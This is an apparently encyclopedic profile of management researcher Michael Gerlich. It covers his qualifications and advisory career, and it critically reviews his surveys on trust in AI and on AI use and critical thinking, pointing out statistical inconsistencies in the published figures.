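# Michael Gerlich: career and research on AI and society

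## Education, advisory work and posts at SBS Swiss Business School

Michael Gerlich is a management and social researcher at SBS Swiss Business School (SBS) in Kloten, near Zurich, where he heads the Center for Strategic Corporate Foresight and Sustainability (CSCFS). Corporate foresight is the systematic study of possible futures to inform an organisation's decisions. Gerlich became widely known in January 2025, when the journal *Societies* published his survey of 666 people in the UK, which linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. Critical thinking means analysing, evaluating and combining information to reach a reasoned judgement. The survey also covered cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task, such as remembering or judging, to an outside aid. People do this when they write a shopping list and, to a greater degree, when they ask an AI model which of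 two job offers to accept.

Gerlich's listed publications on AI begin in 2023. His biographies place most of his earlier career in business, government advice and development finance. Parts of that career are hard to document, mostly because the biographies give few dates.

### Degrees and certificates

Gerlich's qualifications are better dated than the rest of his record. The fullest list is on his SBS Swiss Business School staff page, *Prof. Dr. Michael Gerlich*, and a shorter one is on *Dr Michael Gerlich*, his staff page at Anglia Ruskin University (ARU), the British university where he has also taught. The table follows the SBS list in date order.

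| Year | Qualification | Awarding body | Also listed by ARU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Certified Banker | Bayerische Hypotheken- und Wechselbank, Munich | No |
| 1991 | Certified Auditing Assistant | Chamber of Auditors, Rhineland-Palatinate | No |
| 1993 | Diplom-Betriebswirt | Trier, Germany | Yes |
| 1993 | PhD | "PWU (now CMU)", Los Angeles | No |
| 2012 | Certificate in Strategic Performance Management | University of Cambridge | No |
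| 2012 | Master Coach | Behavioral Coaching Institute, New York | Yes |
| 2016 | Certificate in Transformational Leadership | University of Cambridge | No |
| 2018 | Master of Business Administration (MBA) | University of Cambridge | Yes |
| 2022 | PhD | ARU | Yes |

The Diplom-Betriebswirt is a German degree in business management, which both universities translate as an MA. According to ARU, Trier's University of Applied Sciences awarded Gerlich's degree, and his 2022 doctorate was in business and management.

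The word "Cambridge" in several of Gerlich's biographies can be misleading. His MBA and two short certificates are from the University of Cambridge, through its Judge Business School, but his 2022 doctorate is from ARU, a separate institution with a campus in the city of Cambridge. The top of his SBS staff page lists "Ph.D., MBA (University of Cambridge)" after his name. The bracket could seem to cover both degrees, but the dated list lower down makes clear that it refers to the MBA.

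"PWU" in the entry for 1993 is Pacific Western University, and "CMU" is California Miramar University in San Diego, which abbreviates its name to CalMU. According to California Miramar University's *A History of Innovation*, Pacific Western dates from 1976. CalMU was formed in 2005 and bought Pacific Western's assets that year, including its California state approval. Pacific Western then moved to San Diego, taught its remaining students over 18 months and closed in early 2007.

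California's regulator, the Bureau for Private Postsecondary Education, treats Pacific Western University and CalMU as the same institution. The heading of its *Modified Citation Order* (2026), which concerns an unrelated matter, describes CalMU as "formerly known as Pacific Western University". But when CalMU applied for accreditation later in 2007, the accrediting agency decided that the two were distinct institutions. Pacific Western's graduates could not receive CalMU diplomas, and CalMU passed their student records to a separate custodian. "Pacific Western University" is therefore the more exact name to use for the 1993 degree.

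ARU's list omits that doctorate, the banking and auditing certificates, and the two short Cambridge courses. The brief biographies printed by conference organisers usually give only the ARU doctorate and the Cambridge MBA.

### Advice to governments

Twenty-five years passed between Gerlich's Trier degree and his MBA, and much of the career described in his biographies presumably falls in that period. SBS Swiss Business School describes him as a former adviser to the president and the prime minister of Kyrgyzstan, to the Cabinet of Ministers in Uzbekistan and to various ministers for economic affairs in Azerbaijan. All three countries became independent when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and had to move away from planned economies. ARU describes his field as economic development, which is consistent with this advisory work.

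Almost the same sentence about the three governments appears in IRMA's *Michael Gerlich*, an author profile from an association for research on information management; in *Dr. Michael Gerlich*, a speaker profile on a University of Latvia conference site; and in PDA's *Michael Gerlich*, from a pharmaceutical industry association. These should probably count as one source, because speakers and authors normally supply their own biographies and the similar wording suggests a common text. The evidence for the advisory posts is therefore Gerlich's own account, reprinted by employers and event organisers, and includes no statement from any of the three governments.

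That is no reason to think the account false, since there are often few public records of ministers' advisers, particularly from the years before governments put their paperwork online. But none of the profiles names the president or prime minister he advised, and Kyrgyzstan has had several of each since independence. It is also unclear who employed him. A government may hire an adviser directly, or a foreign development agency may pay for one and place that person in a ministry, and these are quite different jobs.

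The length of this work also varies from one biography to the next:

- Youth Forum Switzerland's *Dr. Michael Gerlich*, another speaker profile, has "more than 15 years" as a high-ranking government adviser.
- IRMA has "the past 25 years", and SBS "more than 25 years".
- ARU has "more than 30 years".

The figures differ partly because the organisations count different things. The 15 years cover government advice alone. ARU's 30 years cover work "amongst political and economic elites", as an adviser and as a business leader in central Europe and the post-Soviet countries. SBS and IRMA fall in between, attaching their 25 years to his advisory posts and then adding his positions at development institutions in the same sentence. All three figures could therefore be true if he spent about 15 years advising governments within a longer career.

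ARU's figure of thirty years is still the hardest to reconcile with the other dates. The newest article on its page is from 2022, but in 1992 Gerlich had not yet finished his degree in Trier. He may have been working while he studied, or ARU may have revised the text later without adding newer articles. It is unclear which explanation is right, because start and end years are missing for all of the posts.

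### Development institutions and business

SBS and IRMA both credit Gerlich with "leading positions" at German development bodies and at the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries. Neither gives a job title, a country or a year. The profiles from Latvia and PDA refer more vaguely to leading positions in industry, without mentioning these institutions.

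The two fuller versions also disagree about which German institution he worked for. The SBS page, the only source for KfW, lists "GIZ / KfW (the German Development Bank)", while IRMA lists only GIZ and describes it as the German Development Bank. That description suits KfW, which is a state-owned bank. GIZ is a federal enterprise that supports the German government's work in international development. According to an *Organization Overview* of GIZ, it was formed on 1 January 2011 by merging three older bodies, including GTZ, the German agency for technical cooperation. If Gerlich's post dates from before 2011, it would have been with one of these predecessors.

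ARU calls Gerlich a former chief executive and says he has worked on brand strategies for new products, international consumer analysis in the food industry, and "brand stretching" for global brands, which means using an established brand name to sell a new type of product. ARU does not name the companies.

A notice from ADA University (2020) in Baku, Azerbaijan, does name an employer. It announced a public online lecture by Gerlich on 18 December 2020, on management in fast-changing environments, and introduced him as an adjunct professor at ADA and "CEO Snack Cluster of Gilan Holding", an Azerbaijani business group. The notice's headline shortens this to chief executive of Gilan Holding, which would be a much bigger job. The longer title is probably more accurate, because two words are more likely to have been dropped from the headline than invented in the notice, and a snack business matches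 the food-industry experience that ARU describes. The notice is still second-hand evidence, since it comes from ADA rather than Gilan, but it gives a date and a named employer, which the rest of the business and advisory record lacks.

### Teaching before and alongside SBS

ADA's notice also confirms his academic post there, because the university was describing its own teacher. ARU likewise describes its own teacher, and gives his position as Distance Learning Tutor. He joined ARU in January 2021, a month after the Baku lecture and the year before his doctorate there. His subjects at ARU are marketing communications, the marketing of financial and professional services, strategic management, and leadership and change. *Michael Gerlich*, an entry in the course directory Coursalytics, calls him a lecturer in marketing and strategy at ARU, but it copies the rest of its biography from ARU word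 for word, so the university's own title is more reliable.

For his other teaching the evidence is again biographical:

- At the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) he taught two courses, Business in a Global Context and Core Management Concepts, according to ARU. ARU puts this in the past tense; IRMA has him still teaching at LSE. Neither profile gives years.
- At Maastricht School of Management in the Netherlands he taught change management to MBA students, also according to ARU.
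- At Tashkent State Economic University in Uzbekistan he was dean of the International Business School. Only IRMA has this post, which is odd for a deanship, as it would be the most senior academic position he held before SBS.

ARU also says he has taught at universities in the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan. An employer's page is somewhat more reliable than a conference brochure, since a university has some reason to check what its staff have done. The sources used here include no confirmation from LSE or Maastricht of his posts there, but school websites often keep no lasting record of short teaching contracts like these.

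### His work at SBS

SBS teaches business and management at bachelor's, master's and MBA level. It also has students working towards a Doctor of Business Administration (DBA), a doctorate aimed mainly at experienced managers, and runs executive education, which is further training for working managers.

Gerlich is head of CSCFS, head of Executive Education and a member of the senior faculty. He teaches on the bachelor's, master's and MBA programmes and supervises DBA students. SBS gives no starting dates for these roles, but he was head of CSCFS by 18 November 2025, the date of an item that lists him in that post (SBS Swiss Business School, 2025). The Coursalytics directory lists him as "Senior Lecturer" at SBS, a title missing from the school's current page. It could be an earlier rank, but the entry is undated.

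CSCFS combines research with a good deal of public information. In SBS Swiss Business School's *Center for Strategic Corporate Foresight and Sustainability*, the centre's own page, the school sets out its approach under four headings:

- academic and applied research on new technologies, human behaviour and changes in society
- strategic foresight, meaning the study of trends, uncertainties and possible future scenarios
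- the environmental, social and economic sides of long-term business development
- exchange between academics and practitioners.

Foresight in this sense means describing several plausible futures and asking how an organisation would fare in each, whereas a forecaster tries to predict what will happen. A manufacturer might test its investment plans against one future with cheap energy and another with strict carbon limits, and prefer a plan that works in both. Gerlich has written on the centre's subject himself, publishing a handbook on strategic analysis and corporate foresight in 2023.

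For a general audience, CSCFS publishes news on sustainability and emerging technologies, a guide to Swiss programmes that help businesses with sustainability, and a podcast called *The Future Today*. It covers these subjects together because technology, human behaviour, economic change and environmental pressure affect one another, so a company that plans for only one of them may miss the effects of the others.

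Much of Gerlich's visible work for the school is now public speaking about AI. In one week of November 2025 he gave a keynote on AI tools and critical thinking at the Future Innovation Summit in Dubai and another at the Future Talent Forum, held at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus. The second talk was on cognitive offloading at work and, in the words of its title, "the Human Costs of Convenience".

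Gerlich's ARU and SBS pages describe his research differently. ARU's page presents him as a qualitative researcher experienced in ethnography (close observation of a group from within) and interviews, with interests in elites, consumer behaviour, marketing and change in transitioning economies. It does not mention AI. SBS introduces him as "a sociologist and social behavioral scientist" who investigates how technologies like AI affect society, companies and individuals, and lists elites and consumer behaviour further down. The newest article on ARU's page is from 2022 and SBS's list runs to 2025, so the difference probably reflects a change in his work during those years more than a disagreement between the two employers.

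## Early research: from elites and marketing to AI, 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, Gerlich moved from writing about politicians and shoppers to writing mostly about AI. SBS Swiss Business School lists 20 of his peer-reviewed articles from those years. The table sorts them by the subject in their titles.

| Year | Elites and politics | Management | Consumers and influencers | AI and virtual people |
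|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Gerlich continued to write about elites after he began researching AI, with a 2024 article on the fragmentation of the US elite and the "Road to Autocracy".

### Political elites

In political sociology, an elite is the small group of people, such as party leaders, generals, senior judges and the owners of large companies, whose positions let them shape a country's main decisions. The term "elite configuration" refers to who belongs to this group, how many separate centres of power it has, and whether they all accept the same rules.

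Elite theorists use such configurations to explain why regimes last or fail. Where several independent elites compete under rules they all accept, a party that loses an election can give up power without fearing ruin, and democracy tends to survive. If one faction gains control of the courts, the army, the press and big business, no one can stop it, and the country can become authoritarian while still holding elections. Gerlich applied this explanation to Turkey in *How Elite Configurations Explain Shifts from Democracy to Authoritarian or Totalitarian Regimes* (2021). That is a strong causal claim for a study of one country, because a single case can show a plausible route from a change in the elite to a change of regime but can't easily rule out that something else, such as an economic crisis, caused both.

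Gerlich then turned to Azerbaijan, where he had also advised ministers. In 2022 he wrote about why Western methods of change management fail in societies with high power distance, where people largely accept that power is unequal. In 2023, in *Devoid Elites and the Need for a New Elite Configuration*, he used Azerbaijan as his example of post-Soviet societies. The title suggests that by then he was recommending a change in the elite as well as explaining the elite's effects.

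His other management articles from these years cover top managers' bonuses, employees' expectations (also the subject of a 2023 book chapter), a "360 Management Framework", and short-term thinking in German, British and American companies.

### From influencers to AI

Gerlich came to AI research from marketing. In 2021 he published an article on how COVID-19 changed consumer behaviour, and in 2022 he published another on micro-influencers during the pandemic. Micro-influencers promote products on social media to a fairly small audience, often a few tens of thousands of followers. Companies hire them because their followers may feel they know them, and Gerlich's 2023 article on micro-influencers is about the power of these "personal connections".

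Because micro-influencers have small audiences, a company needs many of them to reach as many people as one celebrity does, and finding them by hand is slow. In 2023 Gerlich, Walaa Elsayed and Konstantin Sokolovskiy published an article on using AI as a marketing tool to analyse public opinion and identify human micro-influencers and "nano" influencers, who have even smaller audiences.

The same year, Gerlich published *The Power of Virtual Influencers*. A virtual influencer is a computer-generated character with its own social media account, and people usually write its posts. This work led him to ask whether consumers would trust a character they know is not a person. He extended the question beyond marketing in a 2024 article on trust in "virtual humans" across different settings, and his surveys about AI itself also address it.

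### Acceptance of AI and trust in it

For *Perceptions and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2023, Gerlich surveyed 1,389 people in the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland and ran focus groups. He calls the participants "scholars" in the abstract but probably means respondents, since his research questions are about the general public and the lowest level of education on the questionnaire is high school.

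The respondents rated statements about AI from 1 to 6. Gerlich then used regression, a statistical method for estimating how well several answers together predict another, to see who regards AI as a solution to social, climate and global problems. The two statistically significant predictors in all four countries were feeling comfortable with AI products and believing that AI is the future of humankind. A basic understanding of AI, cultural background and cultural beliefs were not significant in any of the countries.

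Together the predictors accounted for 83% to 86% of the variation in each country, which is remarkably high for a survey of attitudes. The questions probably overlap. Someone who thinks AI is the future of humankind will usually also think it can solve global problems, because both answers express much the same enthusiasm. The figures for the four countries combined also contain an error. The article gives a correlation of 0.838 and an R-squared (the share of variation explained) of 0.837, but R-squared should be the square of the correlation, or about 0.70.

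According to SBS Swiss Business School's *2023/2024 Study on preferential trust in AI over human judgment* (2025), the virtual-influencer and acceptance studies suggested that people trusted AI more than humans, which led to a new study of why. For *Exploring Motivators for Trust in the Dichotomy of Human—AI Trust Dynamics* (2024), Gerlich collected 894 responses in the UK and analysed 451. The questionnaire still drew on his marketing research, asking people to compare their trust in information from AI with their trust in human influencers.

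About two-thirds of the 451 respondents trusted AI more than humans. On a six-point scale, 106 had full trust in AI over humans and 198 had high trust, while 17 had low trust and 130 had none. The most common reason for trusting AI was that it can judge situations neutrally (61% of responses), followed by its having no interests of its own (41%). When it came to humans, 49% of responses mentioned self-interest and 37% said that humans lie most of the time.

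Nobody in *Exploring Motivators for Trust* is at points 3 or 4, the middle of the scale, which is suspicious because undecided people would normally be there. Gerlich also left out half of the responses. SBS describes the 451 he kept as "valid completions", which suggests that the others were incomplete, but if the selection also removed undecided people, the two-thirds figure is weak evidence about the UK population.

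The statistical tests are inconclusive. Gerlich compared the share of people at each level with an expected 50%, an odd baseline for a question with six possible answers. He also found a correlation of 0.96 between trusting AI and distrusting humans, where 1 would be a perfect match. This could reflect people's actual attitudes, but a question that makes people choose between AI and humans would produce much the same result. His wider model of trust does not fit the data especially well. Its SRMR, which measures the gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies, is 0.115, and researchers commonly want 0.08 or less.

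### Public anxieties

In *Public Anxieties About AI* (2024), Gerlich found much more fear of AI than widespread trust in it might suggest. He began with five focus groups of ten people each, then anonymously surveyed 867 people across the UK and interviewed 53 of them.

At the start of the focus groups, about 85% of participants said they had no significant worries about AI, but by the end 88% said they did. Gerlich attributes the change to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. He thinks participants had been afraid all along but did not want to look opposed to progress. The high levels of worry in the anonymous survey support this explanation.

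But between the two counts, participants also heard examples of AI replacing workers. These examples may have created some of the fear, as one participant's comment suggests: "I didn't think it was a real concern before". To tell the two explanations apart, Gerlich would have needed some groups that talked for as long without hearing the examples.

In the survey, 96% of respondents were highly anxious about the speed of AI development, 91% about job losses and 88% about data privacy. The wording probably raised these figures. Most of the statements described a harm, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement would have counted as anxious.

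The 91% figure needs particular care because Gerlich links it to a statement, "AI poses a significant threat to jobs in my industry", that is not in the questionnaire printed with the article. The two questions on jobs there are about job losses in general and job security for future generations, and people can expect AI to destroy many jobs without fearing for their own.

The correlations are even less reliable. Gerlich reports a correlation of 0.93 between country of origin and fear of job loss, then says that it "must be rejected" because most respondents came from the same country and nearly all gave similar answers. He still uses it in the conclusion as evidence that foreign workers are more afraid. He also reports a correlation of 0.926 between worries about data privacy and worries about who controls AI, but the figure for security and control in his table is −0.02. The interviews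 are more useful because they show what people had in mind. A customer service worker talked about self-service kiosks, and a software engineer wondered how long before AI made the role redundant.

Gerlich names two limits himself: he had no data on respondents' regions or industries, and the results may not apply outside the UK.

### The *Brace for Impact* scenario

Gerlich had also asked experts about unemployment, and their answers were more alarming than the public's. *Brace for Impact* (2024) presents a scenario for AI and international politics from 2025 to 2040. It followed his *Handbook of Strategic Analysis and Corporate Foresight* (2023) and is his most ambitious foresight work from this period.

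He built it with the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing a summary of the group's. The panel had 30 senior specialists from organisations such as Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and the United Nations. Their answers to open questions in the first round produced 1,947 separate factors. Gerlich grouped these into themes and possible scenarios, which the experts assessed in the second round and confirmed or adjusted in the third.

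He then combined the main uncertainties, such as how fast companies adopt AI and how stable alliances remain, into several possible futures. To put numbers on them he used a Monte Carlo simulation. This means giving each uncertain quantity a range of possible values, drawing one value from every range at random, and repeating the exercise thousands of times to see how often each outcome occurs. These are some of the results:

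| Prediction for the period to 2040 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI develops faster than governments can regulate it | 100% |
| AI and quantum computing increase security risks | 100% |
| AI raises unemployment to 40–50% | 90% |
| Governments cannot manage the consequences of that unemployment | 90% |
| Medicine and technology advance rapidly | 90% |
| Depression and other mental health problems increase | 80% |
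| The Russia–Ukraine war expands | 70% |
| People lose trust in human relationships and institutions | 65% |
| AI helps to develop solutions for sustainability | 60% |
| Governments are prepared for that level of unemployment | 10% |

The numbers are less exact than they look, because the simulation's results depend on its inputs, which came largely from the judgement of 30 experts. Gerlich gives a single probability for each prediction without the spread of the experts' answers, so readers can't tell whether 90% means that nearly everyone agreed or that it averages widely different estimates.

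It is also unclear how the probabilities fit together. Gerlich puts the chance that mass unemployment leads to social unrest, and possibly to conflict abroad, at 65%. If that figure assumes the unemployment happens, which has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.65, or about 59%. If 65% is already the overall chance, the chance of unrest once unemployment happens must be higher, at 0.65 ÷ 0.9, or about 72%.

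The unemployment forecast is extreme, given that US unemployment peaked at about 25% in the Great Depression. Gerlich cites a McKinsey estimate that nearly a third of the activities in 60% of occupations could be automated, but automating a third of a worker's activities does not eliminate the job. Two months later, in *Public Anxieties About AI*, he discussed the economist James Bessen's objection that such forecasts ignore how companies and workers adapt.

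Only a few of the predictions can be checked by the end of 2026, because most have no date earlier than 2040. Unemployment is the easiest to measure, and no large industrial economy has a rate near 40%. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in the first two years, but not yet against the forecast.

The predictions about war are harder to judge because Gerlich did not define them precisely. North Korean troops joined the fighting on Russia's side in late 2024, which expanded the war to another participant but not into the wider regional war he also had in mind. He gave a 75% probability that Israel's foreign policy and regional conflicts would raise the risk of war. Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, but they had already exchanged strikes in April 2024, before he submitted the article. The 100% predictions about regulation and security are safe mostly because they are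 so general.

### Students and critical thinking

All of this work was about what people believe about AI, but in a 2024 article on business education in the UK, Gerlich looked at how using it might affect their abilities. SBS Swiss Business School's *2024 Study on the use of artificial intelligence in modern business education* (2025) describes an experiment with 204 students at a UK business school. For six months, one group took interactive online courses that used AI, while a control group had traditional teaching.

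The study measured thinking with two versions of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, an established test in which people judge whether conclusions and assumptions follow from short texts. A second questionnaire asked students about their attitudes to communication skills and their confidence in using them, but did not directly test how well they communicate.

AI made no statistically significant difference to either. The students started with fairly good skills, so there may have been little room for improvement, and a sample of 204 could miss a small effect in either direction. The type of AI also matters, because an interactive course is built to make students practise, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a finished answer can skip the practice.

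The business school experiment is the closest of these studies to Gerlich's later work, because it also measures critical thinking and he refers to it there. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), which reports his 2025 survey, cites his earlier work for the finding that AI in education does not always improve cognitive or communication skills, particularly among students who are already able. This matches the business school experiment.

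He cites the same work for a second claim, that more trust in AI leads to more cognitive offloading and so to less critical thinking. The source of this claim is less clear. SBS's summary of the experiment has nothing on trust or offloading, and the questionnaire for his trust study had no questions about offloading. The idea would connect his research on trust with his research on thinking, but it looks more like a hypothesis he took into the 2025 survey than something he had already shown.

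### His stated reason for studying AI and thinking

Gerlich told the psychology news site PsyPost in March 2025 that the study "stemmed from the increasing integration of AI tools into everyday life" and from their possible effects on the mind (Dolan, 2025, *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*). He said that few researchers had examined offloading to AI, and that generative AI worried him because its direct answers let people bypass critical thinking. He also said that all of his research concerns the "Human Factor" in introducing AI, which fairly describes his AI surveys but not his work on Turkish politics or managers' bonuses.

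Gerlich did not mention influencers, elites or the business school experiment as reasons. SBS's account supports the step from virtual influencers to trust in AI, and his own citation links the experiment to the 2025 survey. His work on elites and his work on AI both concern whom people allow to decide for them, but these sources don't show that one led to the other, so that link is only a guess.

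The projects overlapped, so the order of publication is a poor guide to the order of the work. The SBS ethics committee approved *Brace for Impact* in March 2023, before *Perceptions and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* came out, and approved *Public Anxieties About AI* that September. Gerlich submitted the 2025 survey on 14 October 2024, three weeks before *Public Anxieties About AI* appeared.

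## The 2025 survey of AI use and critical thinking

Gerlich designed the 2025 survey to test two hypotheses: that people who use AI tools more have weaker critical thinking skills, and that cognitive offloading explains at least part of the link. In *AI Tools in Society* he reports that the data confirm both. The data support the narrower claim that people who said they used AI a lot also tended to describe themselves as less critical, but they don't show that AI weakened anyone's thinking.

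### The questionnaire

Gerlich promoted the survey on social media in the UK, received 669 responses and counted 666 as valid. The form had 23 questions, most with a scale from 1 to 6, and he first tested it on 50 people. He also interviewed 50 of the participants and sorted their comments into themes.

| Subject | Questions | Example of what people rated or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1–5 | Age, education, and how often they do things that need deep concentration |
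| AI use | 6–10 | How often they use AI tools to find information or solve problems |
| Cognitive offloading | 11–15 | How often they use a phone or other device to remember tasks |
| Critical thinking | 16–23 | How often they critically evaluate their sources |

In all eight critical thinking questions, people rate their own habits or confidence, and none of the questions has a right answer. Gerlich describes critical thinking in the survey as both self-reported and "assessed", and says he drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment. That test has 25 multiple-choice questions and 25 open ones, in which people reason about realistic situations. The questionnaire printed with the article, which Gerlich calls the full version, has no questions like these. Dolan also mentions "performance-based evaluations", but the article contains no results from any.

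The "critical thinking scores" are therefore people's opinions of themselves. Someone who is easily fooled may rate their ability to spot fake news higher than a careful reader who knows how hard it is. Gerlich's earlier business school experiment had a better measure in this respect, because it used an established test.

The questions also overlap, because four of the eight on critical thinking are about AI, including one on how often people question the motives behind information from AI tools. People who distrust AI will probably use it less and question it more, which would produce a negative correlation between AI use and critical thinking even if AI had no effect on how anyone thinks.

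The offloading questions cover search engines, phones and looking up answers online, and none mentions AI. One is about whether technology has made finding information faster, which is hardly offloading. The survey's questions on offloading and AI use are also hard to tell apart. Question 6 is about using AI tools to find information, with virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, and question 11 is about using search engines to find it quickly. Gerlich counts search engines as AI tools when he discusses the interviews. The survey is probably better evidence about digital habits in general than about chatbots, which the form never mentions.

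### Correlation and mediation

Gerlich reports a correlation between AI use and critical thinking of −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0 there is no straight-line relationship, and at −1 every increase in one goes with a perfectly predictable decrease in the other. Squaring Gerlich's two figures gives the proportion of variation that AI use and critical thinking share, which is 24% or 46%.

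Mediation analysis divides such a link into two parts. Gerlich first estimated the total effect, which is the difference in critical thinking that goes with a one-unit difference in AI use. He then asked how much of it remains when people have the same level of offloading. The remainder is the direct effect, and the rest is the indirect effect, which runs through offloading:

- The total effect was −0.42.
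- The indirect effect was −0.25.
- The direct effect was −0.17.

The two parts add up to the total, and offloading accounts for about 60% of it (0.25 ÷ 0.42). All three figures were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The word "effect" is misleading here, though. Gerlich surveyed each participant only once, so he does not know whether a person's AI use, offloading or critical thinking changed first. He chose the order of the three when he set up the analysis, and the same data can be analysed with them in a different order.

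Gerlich's correlations give little support to the assumed order, in which AI use leads to offloading and offloading reduces critical thinking. In the table that reports a correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking, the correlation is 0.72 between AI use and offloading and −0.75 between offloading and critical thinking. Among people with equal AI use, the link between offloading and critical thinking is (−0.75 + 0.72 × 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.72²), or about −0.54. Multiplying this by 0.72 gives an indirect effect of −0.39, which is 57% of −0.68 and close to Gerlich's own figure.

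The influence could also run the other way, with people who think less critically handing over more tasks and therefore using AI more. The same calculation in reverse puts offloading's share at 53% of the total. Both versions fit the correlations equally well, so the mediation result does not favor either.

Something else could also cause all three. A person who enjoys working through problems might check more sources and ask AI for fewer answers, and someone with a rushed job might do the opposite. Gerlich says his main regression controls for demographic variables, but education is the only one in the printed results. Age is missing, which is a serious gap because he found that younger people use AI more and rate their critical thinking lower.

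Gerlich told Dolan that the study shows "correlations rather than direct causation", and Dolan raised the possibility that weaker critical thinkers are simply more inclined to use AI. Gerlich is less careful in the article itself, where he writes that his analyses "demonstrate that high AI tool usage negatively impacts critical thinking". Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, also surveyed people at a single point in time, and explicitly rule out conclusions about cause or which came first.

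At the end of his article, Gerlich recommends following people for several years and running experiments that change how much they use AI. Either would provide much stronger evidence than the survey. He later ran an experiment on how people prompt AI models.

### Age, education and the interviews

Participants aged 17 to 25 reported the most AI use and offloading and the lowest critical thinking, while those aged 46 and over reported the reverse. Gerlich does not give average scores for the age groups, so the size of the gap is unclear. The gap may exist partly because older people have had more time to learn to judge sources, or because they think better of their own judgement.

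People with more education rated their critical thinking higher (a correlation of 0.34) and used AI less (−0.34). Gerlich told Dolan that education could play "a crucial role" in limiting the harm from depending on AI. But educated people's higher scores don't show that education protects them from this harm, because that would require AI use to make less difference to their scores than to other people's.

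Gerlich's regression includes a test of whether education weakens the link between AI use and critical thinking. The estimated link is −1.76, and each step up in education weakens it by 0.02, so the three steps from "some college" to a doctorate weaken it by 0.06 in total. This effect is only just significant (p = 0.046) and, even if real, would be too small to be of much practical use.

In the interviews, one participant said, "I feel like I'm losing my ability to think critically", and another said they had neither the time nor the skills to check AI's answers. More educated participants more often described cross-checking those answers. An older participant preferred to read several sources, for fear of losing the ability to analyse things alone.

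Gerlich treats the interviews as confirmation of the survey results, but they have the same weakness. People can notice that they have stopped working things out for themselves much more easily than they can tell whether they are still able to.

### Problems in the published figures

Several of the published figures contradict each other. The most important disagreement is between the two sets of correlations:

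| Pair | Full correlation table | Summary table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Gerlich presents the second set as a summary of the relationships between the same variables and does not explain why the figures differ. He may have measured critical thinking with a single question in the full table and with all eight in the summary, since the text gives almost the same figure, −0.494, for a variable called "Evaluate_Sources". But that would not explain why the correlation between AI use and offloading also changes.

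The regression fits a correlation of −0.49 better than one of −0.68. AI use and seven other predictors together explain 24.4% of the variation in critical thinking. A regression of this kind can't explain less than one of its predictors does alone, and a correlation of −0.68 would mean that AI use explains 46% by itself. If −0.49 is right, the mediation result is in doubt, because the correlations in the full table imply that offloading accounts for only about 38% of the total effect instead of 60%. If the model is reversed, so that critical thinking affects AI use, the same correlations put offloading's share at 83%.

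Two other results in the regression are odd. Relying on AI for decisions has a coefficient of +1.05, meaning that people who relied on it more had higher critical thinking scores after adjusting for their other answers. This is the opposite of what Gerlich's theory predicts, and he does not discuss it. Activities that need deep thinking have a positive correlation with critical thinking (0.35) but a negative coefficient (−0.36), and Gerlich describes their influence as positive in one paragraph and negative in another. Signs can change like this when predictors overlap heavily, which is a good reason to be cautious about interpreting any single coefficient.

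Gerlich also used analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce. He says one table shows the effect of AI use on critical thinking scores, but the table lists only education, gender, occupation and age. It therefore can't support his statement that scores differ significantly between levels of AI use.

Gerlich also used a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 37% of the variation in critical thinking, but only 11.8% in cross-validation, which tests a model on people it was not trained on. Much of the 37% probably reflects chance patterns in this sample. The drop suggests that the model does not work well on new data, although Gerlich writes that cross-validation helps to show that it does. A separate test (p = 0.0099) indicates that the model meets the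 low standard of doing better than chance.

The sample is also unusual. Of the 666 participants, 323 (48%) had doctorates and another 182 had master's degrees, and half were in middle or top management. The table of education levels lists nobody with only a high school education, yet Gerlich describes two of the interviewees as high school graduates. Only 30 people were aged 36 to 45, so almost everyone in his "middle-aged" group of 26 to 45 was under 36.

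Gerlich defends the size of the sample with a standard formula:

n = Z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E² = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

Here Z is the value for 95% confidence, p is the expected proportion and E is a margin of error of five percentage points. The formula gives the number of people needed to estimate a percentage when everyone in the population is equally likely to be picked. People who answer a notice on social media choose to take part, so a sample of 666 can be as unrepresentative as a sample of 100. The formula also does not give the number of people needed for a mediation analysis.

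### The correction and the critics

*Societies* corrected one error on 10 September 2025. According to Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), the table on deep thinking activities had been a copy of the table on critical thinking scores. He supplied a new table and stated that the scientific conclusions were unaffected.

The new table's figures for education and for unexplained variation are the same as those in the table on critical thinking, which is supposed to describe a different outcome. These figures probably belong to deep thinking, because the answers to the deep-thinking question, which Gerlich prints separately, have a total variation of about 1,264, almost exactly what the new table implies. If so, the table on critical thinking has the wrong label or the wrong contents, and the correction did not fix it.

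The figures are hard to believe even as results on deep thinking. They imply that education explains more than 80% of the variation in how often people do deep-thinking activities. Gerlich also tested the same relationship using ranks instead of the raw answers, and that result implies about 2%.

Gerlich's statement that the conclusions are unaffected is reasonable if only the duplicated table is considered, since his main argument rests on the correlations and the mediation analysis. It does not resolve the contradictions in those results.

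Nebu Pookins criticised the study's method in a Substack post on 15 February 2026. The University of Maine at Presque Isle (UMPI) summarised his objections:

- The sample is not representative.
- The survey measures what people believe about themselves instead of how well they think.
- Many questions that are meant to measure different things are essentially the same.

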